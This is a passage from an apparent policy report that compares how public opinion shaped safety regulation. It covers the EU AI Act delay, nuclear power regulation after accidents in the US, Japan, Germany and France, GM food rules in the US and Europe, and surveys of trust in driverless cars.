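Civil society groups had been lobbying against a delay for months. In July 2025, before the Commission had proposed one, 43 associations asked it not to delay or reopen the act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. The digital rights network EDRi later argued that the EU should have focused on guidance, resources and enforcement, and that the final deal also weakened transparency (EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026)). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews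 (2025) that a biased AI model could deny someone a loan without that person knowing AI was involved.

There were strong practical reasons for some delay, and even opponents of the delay accepted that companies needed more guidance. But missing standards can't justify weaker transparency, and the EU could have hired more people to finish the preparations sooner. Changing the law instead fits the Commission's stated aim of reducing the burden on companies.

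Public demand does not explain the delay. The surveys described here did not cover it directly, but they suggest that most Europeans would not have asked for it. Majorities in all seven EU countries that Sacchi and Buzzelli studied favoured an independent authority to regulate generative AI, and AlgoSoc had found that citizens were much less keen than governments on lighter rules. An EU survey in June 2026 again found support for regulated AI that respects European values, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. In the same survey, though, 82% wanted less dependence on technology from outside the EU, a figure that people who thought strict rules were holding back European companies could cite in favour of the delay.

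Politicians suffered no obvious harm from ignoring the demand for rules. When the Commission proposed the delay, Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quoted a prediction that members of the European Parliament might hesitate to change laws they had just passed. By March 2026 a majority of them favoured the delay, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026), and in June the Parliament adopted the omnibus. Social Europe describes AI in Europe as a "low-salience but high-intensity issue", one on which a few people feel strongly and most pay little attention. Culpepper would expect business to do well on a subject like deadlines for technical standards.

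The omnibus did make the law stricter in one respect, by banning apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. So the EU, too, acted quickly against a harm anyone can picture, while the same amendment gave companies more time to make hiring and lending systems safe.

### The public or industrial policy?

Industrial policy explains the main decisions in all three places better than public opinion does. South Korea wrote its law largely to build up an AI industry, then suspended the penalties. India avoided a general law for the sake of growth. The EU went furthest in regulation, then postponed its most expensive duties when companies and officials became more worried about competitiveness. Between late 2025 and the middle of 2026, all three chose lighter or later enforcement, even though attitudes to AI differ among their publics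 and there is little sign that any of those publics had asked for the change.

Deepfakes are the exception. All three governments acted on them as most of their citizens presumably wanted, and national optimism seems to have made little difference. As with dangerous dogs in Britain, the victims are obvious and no powerful industry opposes regulation.

Governments may also regulate to keep people optimistic. South Korea's law has "trust" in its full title, India's first principle is that trust is necessary for people to adopt AI, and supporters of the EU's act promised that clear rules would create trust. A government with this motive has a reason to regulate even when its public is relaxed, which would help explain the South Korean law. But it would tend to favour measures that people notice, such as labels, over expensive testing they never see.

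Public mood might still affect how strict the rules are. The EU has the most worried publics of the three, and its largest fixed fine is about 2,000 times South Korea's. But with only three cases, we cannot separate the effect of mood from the effects of the EU's greater market power and longer experience of regulating technology. South Korea will soon provide a more direct test, when it decides whether to start fining companies in 2027. Industry wants a longer delay, while most people in the 2025 survey wanted the government to intervene when AI services cause harm.

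## Nuclear power: early enthusiasm, weak regulators and the effect of accidents

AI laws are too new to show how a country's rules change when public opinion does. Nuclear power has a record of more than seventy years, during which individual countries went from enthusiasm to fear and in some cases back again. Three accidents also made news worldwide: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

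### A regulator that was also a promoter

After 1945, American journalists and scientists expected atomic energy to transform daily life. *Newsweek* reported ideas for atomic cars, home power plants and tiny generators to warm or cool clothes. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the government then tried to build an industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, responsible for making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The last two responsibilities often conflicted. In 1955 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

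In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts reported that they had too little information to be sure it would be safe there. The commissioners still voted three to one for a construction permit, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They also refused to show Michigan's governor the experts' report. The reactor started up in 1963, and part of its core melted three years later, without harming the public.

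Congress objected to the secrecy, and in 1957 it required the AEC to publish such reports and hold public hearings. But it put these reforms into a law designed mainly to help the industry. The law added $500 million of government insurance for each reactor to the $60 million that private insurers offered.

In the mid-1960s, utilities began ordering many more reactors, and much larger ones. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) increased its regulatory staff by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems that were supposed to prevent a meltdown. In the tests, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the leak without reaching the core. The test equipment differed greatly from a real reactor, so the results did not prove that the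 plants were unsafe. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, while it hurriedly wrote new rules. When the news came out, the AEC lost much of its credibility.

On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency took over the development of nuclear energy.

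### Did public enthusiasm allow the weak oversight?

Americans in those years were hopeful about nuclear power but had reservations. In a 1957 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 20% were almost sure it would bring great benefits, while 56% thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely. In 1964, 45% expected it to be a benefit to mankind and 28% expected it to be a curse.

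Officials, rather than the public, pushed to build reactors quickly. They feared that the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race", and members of Congress threatened to have the government build reactors itself if private companies were too slow. Even the electricity companies hesitated, because of the cost and the risk of accidents. Public enthusiasm therefore did not cause the weak oversight, but probably helped it last, since few people objected.

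The AEC did become stricter when the public was worried, which supports the weakening claim. In the late 1950s radioactive fallout from weapons tests alarmed the public, and the agency tightened its radiation limits. Protests then helped stop two planned plants, one in New York City and one near California's San Andreas fault. In 1969 two scientists at a government-funded laboratory claimed that the permitted radiation could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year. Most radiation experts thought this greatly exaggerated the danger from nuclear plants, yet in 1971 the AEC proposed to cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public.

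The break-up of the AEC fits the claim less well. In 1976, two years after the break-up, 48% of Americans still favoured building more nuclear plants and 31% opposed it. Organised critics had helped to discredit the AEC without turning most people against nuclear power. President Richard Nixon had asked Congress for a separate licensing agency, and he also wanted faster approvals during the energy crisis.

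Public optimism can also weaken safety by giving officials who depend on it a reason to hide evidence that might reduce it. In the dispute over emergency cooling, the AEC hid unwelcome results partly to preserve public confidence.

### Why people feared nuclear power more than experts did

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used figures on deaths and economic benefits to infer which risks society accepts. He concluded that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. His method assumed that people had accepted the risks they already lived with.

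Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough*, instead asked people directly about risks, an approach that became known as the psychometric study of risk. Members of an Oregon civic group and their spouses judged 30 activities and technologies, including cars, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. They rated the benefits or risks of each, said whether it was safe enough, and scored its risks on nine qualities, such as how voluntary, familiar, controllable and dreaded they were. Contrary to Starr's assumption, participants thought many existing risks were too high. A public that puts up with a risk for years may therefore still want stricter rules.

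Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all nine qualities. People saw its risks as imposed on them, poorly understood and capable of killing many people at once. In a follow-up, members of the same civic group and a sample of students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. Yet both lay groups estimated that it caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. The lay groups were judging the possibility of a catastrophe, whereas the experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths.

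Experts could be wrong too. A large government study in 1975 concluded that the risk from reactors was very small compared with fires, dam failures and plane crashes. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve at the plant stuck open, operators misread the signs and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, but regulators had hardly believed an accident that severe could happen.

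### Public opinion after the three accidents

*The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) compares polls from before and after each accident. It measures acceptance as the share of supporters among respondents who took a side.

| Accident | Countries with data | Median change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 11 | −11 points |
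| Chernobyl, 1986 | 17 | −33 points |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 32 | −17 points |

In the United States, supporters of new nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points before the Three Mile Island accident. Their lead fell to 1 point shortly afterwards but was back to 12 by January 1980, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Opinion had begun to turn before the accident. In October 1978, people opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%.

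Chernobyl had a more lasting effect. Between 62% and 78% of Americans opposed new plants afterwards, depending on the poll. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) found that 60% still opposed them in 1999, while 26% supported them.

Opinion can also change without an accident. Common Dreams (2016) reported that 54% of Americans opposed nuclear energy in 2016, the first time a majority had done so since Gallup began asking in 1994. Republican support had dropped from 68% to 53% in a year. By 2019 Americans were evenly divided, with 49% on each side (Gallup, 2019), and in Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026) 77% were in favour. Bisconti specialises in nuclear communication and its figures include no undecided category, so 77% may overstate support.

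American rules became stricter after Three Mile Island even though most people did not want to abandon nuclear power. The NRC paused new operating licences, demanded better training for operators, put at least two resident inspectors at each plant site and required evacuation plans for everyone within 10 miles. It resumed full-power licensing in August 1980 and licensed more than 40 reactors over the next nine years. *Nuclear reactions*, an article on the aftermath, describes public distrust as a counterweight to industry pressure for looser regulation.

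### Did favourable countries lose more support?

*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) studied 42 countries using a poll that WIN-Gallup took within weeks of the accident, and concluded that attitudes had changed fundamentally, whatever the earlier level of acceptance. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) used the same poll and found that average support across 41 countries other than Japan fell from 51% to 46.5%. Support fell much further in two of the most favourable countries, from 84% to 70% in China and from 87% to 75% in South Korea, but remained far above average in both.

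The poll is weak evidence because respondents had to recall after the accident what they had thought before it, which probably exaggerated the change. Studies using the poll also found opposite patterns. Kim and colleagues found larger drops in countries farther from Japan, while Latré and colleagues found larger drops in nearer ones. Latré and colleagues' result disappeared when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam.

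Bauer and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using polls from before the accident. In their data, countries with higher long-term acceptance lost somewhat more support (a correlation of −0.29 across 31 countries). If there were no relationship, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance in about one in nine samples. The relationship was not significant after they accounted for other factors.

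The polling company GlobeScan asked the same question in 2005 and 2011, and its results suggest the opposite. *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) reports that support for new plants hardly changed in the United States (from 40% to 39%) and rose in Britain (from 33% to 37%), which had both been among the more favourable countries. In Germany, where support was already low, it fell from 22% to 7%.

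A country's reaction to Chernobyl predicted its reaction to Fukushima much better than its earlier enthusiasm did (the two reactions had a correlation of 0.84, though across only 11 countries). Bauer and colleagues think people interpret a new accident through their memory of earlier ones. If so, the first serious AI accident in a country might influence how people there react to later ones.

Nuclear power regained some support in most countries quite soon. NS Energy reports a later Ipsos MORI poll in which support had risen since April 2011 in every country surveyed except Spain, Poland and Japan. The rise, seen in 21 of 24 countries, was largest in the United States. This may mean that support recovers sooner in countries that favour nuclear power, but one country is not enough to establish a pattern.

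### Japan's belief that it could not happen

For decades, Japan's government and power companies assured people that a severe nuclear accident could not happen there. Critics later called this belief the "safety myth". The public tolerated nuclear power more than it welcomed it. In GlobeScan's 2005 survey, 76% of Japanese people opposed building new plants, but only 15% wanted to close the existing ones.

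On 11 March 2011 an earthquake set off a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its backup power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Parliament appointed an independent commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. It interviewed 1,167 people and in July 2012 called the accident "profoundly manmade". The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power to the plant, but they had not prepared for one. The regulator also knew of precautions that American plants had taken after the terrorist attacks of 2001 but had not told the companies about them.

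The commission blamed this on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the industry for expertise. The companies resisted new safety requirements partly because these might interrupt the operation of existing reactors or help people suing to close them. The companies had also said that the plants were already safe, so they could not easily explain why the plants needed more protection. Official optimism therefore directly obstructed safety measures, even though most of the public did not want more reactors.

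In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that this excused the people responsible. In the United States, the AEC had also promoted the industry it regulated and played down doubts about safety, which suggests that this conflict of interest mattered more than national culture.

In September 2012 Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. Its rules, in force since July 2013, require stronger defences against tsunamis and severe accidents at both old and new plants. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because of a possible active fault underneath. By the end of that year, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted. The first two restarts, in 2012, went ahead although 70%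 of the public wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, according to Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012).

### Germany left and France stayed

Opposition to new plants rose by 17 points in both Germany and France between GlobeScan's two surveys, but the two governments took opposite paths.

| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed new plants, 2005 and 2011 | 73%, then 90% | 66%, then 83% |
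| Wanted all plants closed as soon as possible, 2005 and 2011 | 26%, then 52% | 16%, then 25% |
| What the government did | Shut eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023 | Kept nearly all its reactors, strengthened their emergency systems and now plans new ones |

Germans were more likely to want immediate closure, but GlobeScan interviewed them in July 2011, just after parliament voted to abandon nuclear power, so some may have adopted the government's new position rather than helped bring it about.

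Politics and dependence on nuclear power explain much of the contrast. Germany's Green Party had helped to pass an earlier phase-out in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel had just extended the reactors' lives when the accident happened, and two weeks later the Greens made large gains in an important state election. France had no anti-nuclear party as strong, and it got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, while Germany got less than a quarter. The same change in public opinion therefore put more pressure on the German government, because the Greens could win votes from it and closing the plants would cost less.

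### The harm that fear can do

Strong public fear of nuclear power may have caused deaths. Coal smoke kills people every year but frightens them less than reactors do, so a country that closes reactors and burns more coal can become less safe. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. In Japan, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi calculated that higher electricity prices after reactors shut down led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. Fear can also make new plants more expensive through lawsuits, delays and rules that add little safety.

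These estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, but they give good reason to think Germany closed its reactors too early. They are much weaker evidence against safety rules, because most of the harm came from closing working plants, which is different from requiring better cooling, training or tsunami defences. France, for instance, strengthened its reactors and kept using them.

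Fear was only one cause of the American nuclear industry's decline. Utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, when construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. They ordered no more for about 30 years. Stricter oversight didn't prevent existing plants from working well. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, though much of the improvement came from better management.

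Officials and companies were also partly to blame for the fear. The AEC's secrecy gave people a reason to distrust its reassurances, even when those reassurances were correct.

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear power's history supports a limited version of the claim that public optimism weakens pressure for safety measures. A hopeful or tolerant public made it easier for regulators to put the industry first, and public worry led to stricter rules several times. But officials' own ambitions weakened oversight more than public enthusiasm did. South Korea's science ministry now has a similar double role, promoting AI and enforcing the AI Basic Act. Like the AEC, AI companies also have a motive to keep quiet about failures. In a lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of disclosing only a minority of its failures.

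The psychometric findings apply less directly to AI. People choose to use chatbots and know them from daily life, so they may tolerate more risk from chatbots than from a reactor that someone else builds nearby. That tolerance may not extend to an AI system that attacks a hospital or a power grid, because the victims would not have chosen the risk.

Regulators and protesters also had more opportunities to stop a dangerous reactor than they have to stop a dangerous AI system. A nuclear plant takes years to build, needs a licence to operate and stays in one place, where neighbours can oppose it. An AI company in the United States can release a model to millions of people without a federal licence, and if it publishes the model's weights, nobody can reliably recall every copy. Stricter rules after an accident would therefore be less effective at controlling AI systems already in use than they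 were at controlling reactors.

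## Genetically modified food: one technology, two publics, two sets of rules

Genetically modified (GM) food allows a closer comparison than nuclear power, because the same products reached Americans and Europeans at almost the same time. In 1996 American farmers began large-scale planting of maize, soybeans and cotton with added genes, such as ones that let the plants survive a weedkiller or kill insect pests. Shipments reached Europe that autumn. Most Americans took little notice, many Europeans objected, and the European Union adopted much stricter rules. The weakening claim predicts this outcome, but public opinion may not have caused it.

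### The laws diverged first

American and European law diverged before most people had heard of GM food. In 1986 the American government decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to regulate it. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would judge GM food by its contents, like any other food. Companies could consult the agency before selling a GM product but did not have to. The product needed a special label only if the food had changed in an important way, for instance by containing a new allergen.

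The EU regulated the method itself. Under a 1990 directive, companies needed permission to release any GM organism into the environment, even for a small field trial. Public alarm can't explain that choice, because half of EU citizens still supported the development of GM food in 1996, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020).

### Mad cow disease and the first surveys

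In 1999 George Gaskell of the London School of Economics and colleagues compared the European and American publics in the journal *Science*. They used a 1996 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries and an American survey from 1997. The Irish Times' *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans* reports that Americans were much more supportive of GM food and of the authorities that regulated it, although they knew less textbook biology. But they were less comfortable than Europeans with genetic testing and with transplanting animal organs into people, so they were not more hopeful about genetic technology in general.

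The European interviews took place in October and November 1996, according to GESIS's *Eurobarometer 46.1*. That March, after ministers had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe, the British government had announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The crisis gave Europeans a reason to doubt officials who told them that a new food was safe, even though BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. Because the survey came after the announcement, it can't show whether Europeans were warier than Americans before the crisis.

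Later research also points to trust. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* describes a comparison in which 53% to 77% of Americans accepted moving genes between plants, depending on the type of transfer, but only 18% to 38% of the French did. It attributes such differences partly to a "trust gap", because people who trust scientists, public authorities and manufacturers accept GM food more readily.

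European opposition was mostly to GM food rather than to biotechnology in general. *Biotechnology and the European public* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, November 1999) found widespread opposition to GM food but continued support for medical uses. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (Lucht, 2015) reports that in 2010, 53% of Europeans expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next 20 years, while 20% expected them to make it worse. Only 26% supported GM food that year. Someone who saw only the answers to the general question would have classed Europeans as optimists and had no reason to expect their strict food rules.

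Americans were calm about GM food even though most were not convinced it was safe. In a Pew survey cited in *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, only 37% of American adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists. By then they had been eating it for years. Around 2000, over half of American soybeans came from GM seed, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. Products carried no labels, so shoppers had little reason to think about it. Inattention seems to explain the weak pressure in the United States at least as well as optimism does.

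### Europe stops approving GM crops

The EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998. Birks (2000) reports in *GM Foods* that alarming newspaper coverage in Britain peaked during ten days in February 1999, and that major retailers refused to stock GM products. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had enough votes to do so.

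Politicians openly cited public feeling. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* reports that Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer of the Green Party, said Europeans did not want GM food and that it did "not matter what research shows". The halt also affected research. Applications for field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, according to Ichim.

In 2003 the EU adopted the new rules. Any food made from GM ingredients now needs a label, even refined oil that no longer contains modified DNA, although accidental traces of up to 0.9% are exempt. Companies must also keep records for five years of whom they bought GM products from and whom they sold them to. Europe imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed, but meat and milk from animals raised on GM feed need no label, so shoppers aren't told about this major use of GM crops.

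The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU began approving products again in 2004, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay". The panel also found that six European countries had banned products the EU had already approved without an adequate risk assessment to support the bans. It did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval, and the complaint did not cover the labelling laws.

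Winning the case did not lead to widespread GM farming in Europe. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban the cultivation of GM crops, and many did. By Ichim's figures, European farmers grew 120,990 hectares of GM crops in 2018, all in Spain and Portugal, which was about 0.06% of the 191.7 million hectares grown worldwide.

### Vogel's explanation

In *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel (2012) treats GM food as one example of a wider reversal. Between 1960 and 1990, the United States was usually stricter than Europe about risks to health, safety and the environment, including pesticides, car emissions, new medicines and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since about 1990, the EU has more often been stricter. If this is right, neither Americans' tolerance of risk nor Europeans' caution is a fixed trait.

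In a summary for The Regulatory Review, Vogel gives three related causes:

- **Public alarm.** Europeans became alarmed about risks more often and more intensely, while Americans grew more satisfied with the rules they had.
- **The preferences of officials.** American parties split over regulation, whereas European leaders of both left and right supported stricter standards as part of building a single market.
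- **The standard of proof.** American agencies and courts increasingly demanded strong evidence of risk before allowing new rules, which helps to avoid restricting harmless products. After failures such as BSE, Europeans relied more on the precautionary principle, which lets officials act while a danger is still uncertain. This helps to avoid approving harmful products, but at the price of sometimes blocking safe ones.

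European opinion matched the precautionary standard. In a survey of 15 EU countries reported by Hellemans, 86% said GM food should be introduced only if it was proven safe. But few people would disagree with such a statement, and no food can be proven completely safe.

The weakening claim concerns only the first cause, but public alarm could also affect the other two, for example if voters elect officials who want stricter standards. We therefore can't tell from Vogel's account how much the rules would have differed if the European public had been calmer.

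### A random sample of 100 risks

Vogel's critics dispute that there was a general reversal. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, suspected that earlier studies had relied too much on famous cases. They compiled 2,878 risks from published research, ranging from crime to workplace hazards, and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. They also calculated scores that gave less weight to uncertain judgments.

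The average was almost zero, at 0.04 with weighting and −0.02 without. This average is a poor test of Vogel's theory, because when America and Europe swap places on a risk, the scores before and after the swap largely cancel out. If America was stricter about a risk for the first 20 years and Europe for the remaining 15, the average score for that risk would be −5/35, or −0.14. The overall average would therefore be close to zero even if all 100 risks had reversed in this way.

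The changes over time are a better test, and they give Vogel only limited support:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| One side stricter throughout | 20 (Europe 11, United States 9) |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 shifts towards Europe were full reversals of the kind Vogel describes. The overall drift was equivalent to about three to six of the 100 risks reversing and the rest staying the same.

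Famous cases can mislead because disputes between Europe and America attract attention, while risks that both regulate alike get little. Which side looks stricter also depends on the cases chosen. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) found in its case studies that Europe was stricter on GM food, chemicals and climate change, but the United States was stricter on tobacco, fine-particle air pollution and mad cow disease. Although the mad cow crisis had happened in Europe, American regulators limited blood donations to prevent the human form of the disease from spreading. Strict rules evidently do not require a public as alarmed as Europe's was.

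Wiener and colleagues also question Vogel's third cause. American presidents began requiring agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s, well before the supposed reversal, and the EU adopted a similar practice in 2001.

Vogel replied that the book was about important risks caused by business. According to Wiener and colleagues, at least 80 of the 100 sampled risks had business causes, and the same five reversals make up only 6% of those. But this doesn't fully answer Vogel's point about importance, because the sample gives a minor hazard the same weight as a deadly one. The comparison also covers written laws but not their enforcement, and the researchers scored 12 risks as ties because they found no information about them.

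Prominent risks are worth studying to test whether public optimism weakens pressure for safety measures, because governments respond to opinion more when voters are watching. Vogel's cases may show what happens to those risks, while the random sample shows that most regulation doesn't follow a national mood. An earlier review, *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002), tested five kinds of explanation, including risk perception and trade protection, and found that none fully explained the pattern. So Europe's caution about GM food is weak evidence that it will be cautious about AI.

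### Did opinion drive the rules?

European support for developing GM food fell from 50% in 1996 to 39% in 1999, around the time the EU stopped approvals. Public opinion could have helped cause the halt and the stricter laws of 2003, but not the 1990 directive, which came before this decline. Support fell again after the 2003 laws, from 42% in 2002 to 32% in 2005 and 26% in 2010. The later surveys covered more countries, but there is no sign that the laws reassured people. Special labels may even have led people to think GM food was dangerous.

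Retailers turned public worry into pressure faster than voters did. The British supermarket Sainsbury's had sold labelled GM tomato paste briskly, according to Nettleton (1999), a critic of the campaign against GM food, but it stopped selling GM food in 1999. The decision makes commercial sense even if most customers didn't mind GM food. Other ingredients were easy to find, so a supermarket lost little by dropping GM products, whereas keeping them could drive a worried minority of shoppers to a competitor.

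Campaigners probably strengthened the reaction, but it is unclear how much of it they created. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* argues that large campaign groups often followed public opinion instead of leading it. Mayer ran GeneWatch, a group critical of GM crops, so she had an interest in presenting the opposition as spontaneous.

Trade interests mattered too. Few European farmers grew GM crops, so the halt did them little harm and hurt their American competitors. But it also hurt Europe's own biotechnology companies, and Europe went on importing GM feed. Through trade, European opinion also influenced what American companies sold. In 2004 the American company Monsanto dropped plans to sell GM wheat, although no American law had stopped it. Many North American farmers feared they could not sell the wheat in Europe and Japan, as RAND's *Perceptions of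 Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004) describes.

The older difference in law probably made European worry much more powerful. Every GM crop needed approval in Europe, so a few governments could keep new ones off the market by withholding their votes. American opponents had no such step to block and had to win new rules. Polls regularly found that about nine in ten Americans wanted GM food labelled, but Congress did not require it until 2016, after Vermont's labelling law had taken effect. The federal law overrode Vermont's and let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the packet.

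If AI works the same way, public worry will have more influence in countries where companies need permission to release a system. Greater optimism would remove an obstacle to deployment in those countries but might change little elsewhere.

### Looser rules for gene-edited plants

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation on plants made with newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the two categories it creates. Plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will follow a simplified procedure. Plants with more extensive changes will remain under the GM rules, as will those engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides. The regulation will apply two years after it enters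 into force.

Surveys differ on whether Europeans had become less worried about GM food. Ichim argued in 2020 that reform should be easier because the share concerned about GM ingredients in food had fallen from 66% in 2010 to 27% in 2019. But GM ingredients only moved from sixth place among 17 food risks to eighth among 15. The figures for most other risks must therefore have dropped too, which suggests that the question was asked differently in the two surveys.

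The evidence is better that many Europeans already accepted the distinction behind the new law. In 2010, 55% supported apples with genes added only from the same or closely related species, while 33% supported other GM apples. These apples differ from gene-edited plants, but people seem to have cared how far a change departed from ordinary breeding.

The pressure for reform came mainly from producers. Jessica Polfjärd, the regulation's lead negotiator in the European Parliament, defended it as a benefit to farmers, competitiveness and food security, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that thirty farming and food organisations welcomed the result after more than eight years of negotiation. The campaign group GMWatch, in *Review 606*, links the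 industry's progress to Brexit and the rise of the far right, but notes that the restrictions on older GM crops remain in place. A calmer public may have made the change less risky for politicians, but there is little sign that voters asked for it.

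## Driverless cars: speed of deployment and tolerance of accidents

Driverless cars allow a more direct test of the last link in the chain, from political pressure to deployment and tolerance of incidents. Unlike reactors or GM crops, they are AI products. They already carry passengers in China, where most people say they trust them, and in the United States, where most do not. The largest American robotaxi service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its main Chinese rival is Apollo Go, part of the internet company Baidu.

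### Who trusts driverless cars

The clearest comparison comes from a University of Toronto survey of more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, conducted in October and November 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*. Nana Bianca's *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?* reproduces results in which 55% of Chinese respondents trusted self-driving cars a lot or a great deal and 10% did not trust them at all, compared with 51% of Americans who did not trust them at all. A serious robotaxi accident in San Francisco was in the news during those weeks, which may have made the American answers more negative than usual.

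Newer surveys find a similar divide between Asia and Europe. VanNieuwkuyk's *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You* reports a 2026 Ipsos survey in which 62% of Indians considered self-driving cars safe, compared with 18% in France and 20% in Belgium and Hungary. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of driverless cars, with 73% uneasy. But in a 2021 Lloyd's Register Foundation poll, Denmark had the largest share of people who would feel safe in a self-driving car (45%), and in every country more people would feel unsafe than safe.

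The United States has the best long-term data because the motoring organisation AAA has surveyed drivers about their fears for years. The share too afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, then rose again in 2018 (Korosec, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, 2018). In AAA's 2025 survey, about six in ten were afraid and 13% would trust the car (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over that period, even as the services expanded.

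In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reported that 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car as of February 2026. Seventy-one percent said they would be uncomfortable in one, and 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. That share was 40% among those who had ridden in one and 5% among everyone else. Riding may make people more comfortable, but those who already feel comfortable are also more likely to book a ride.

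### The worried country is ahead

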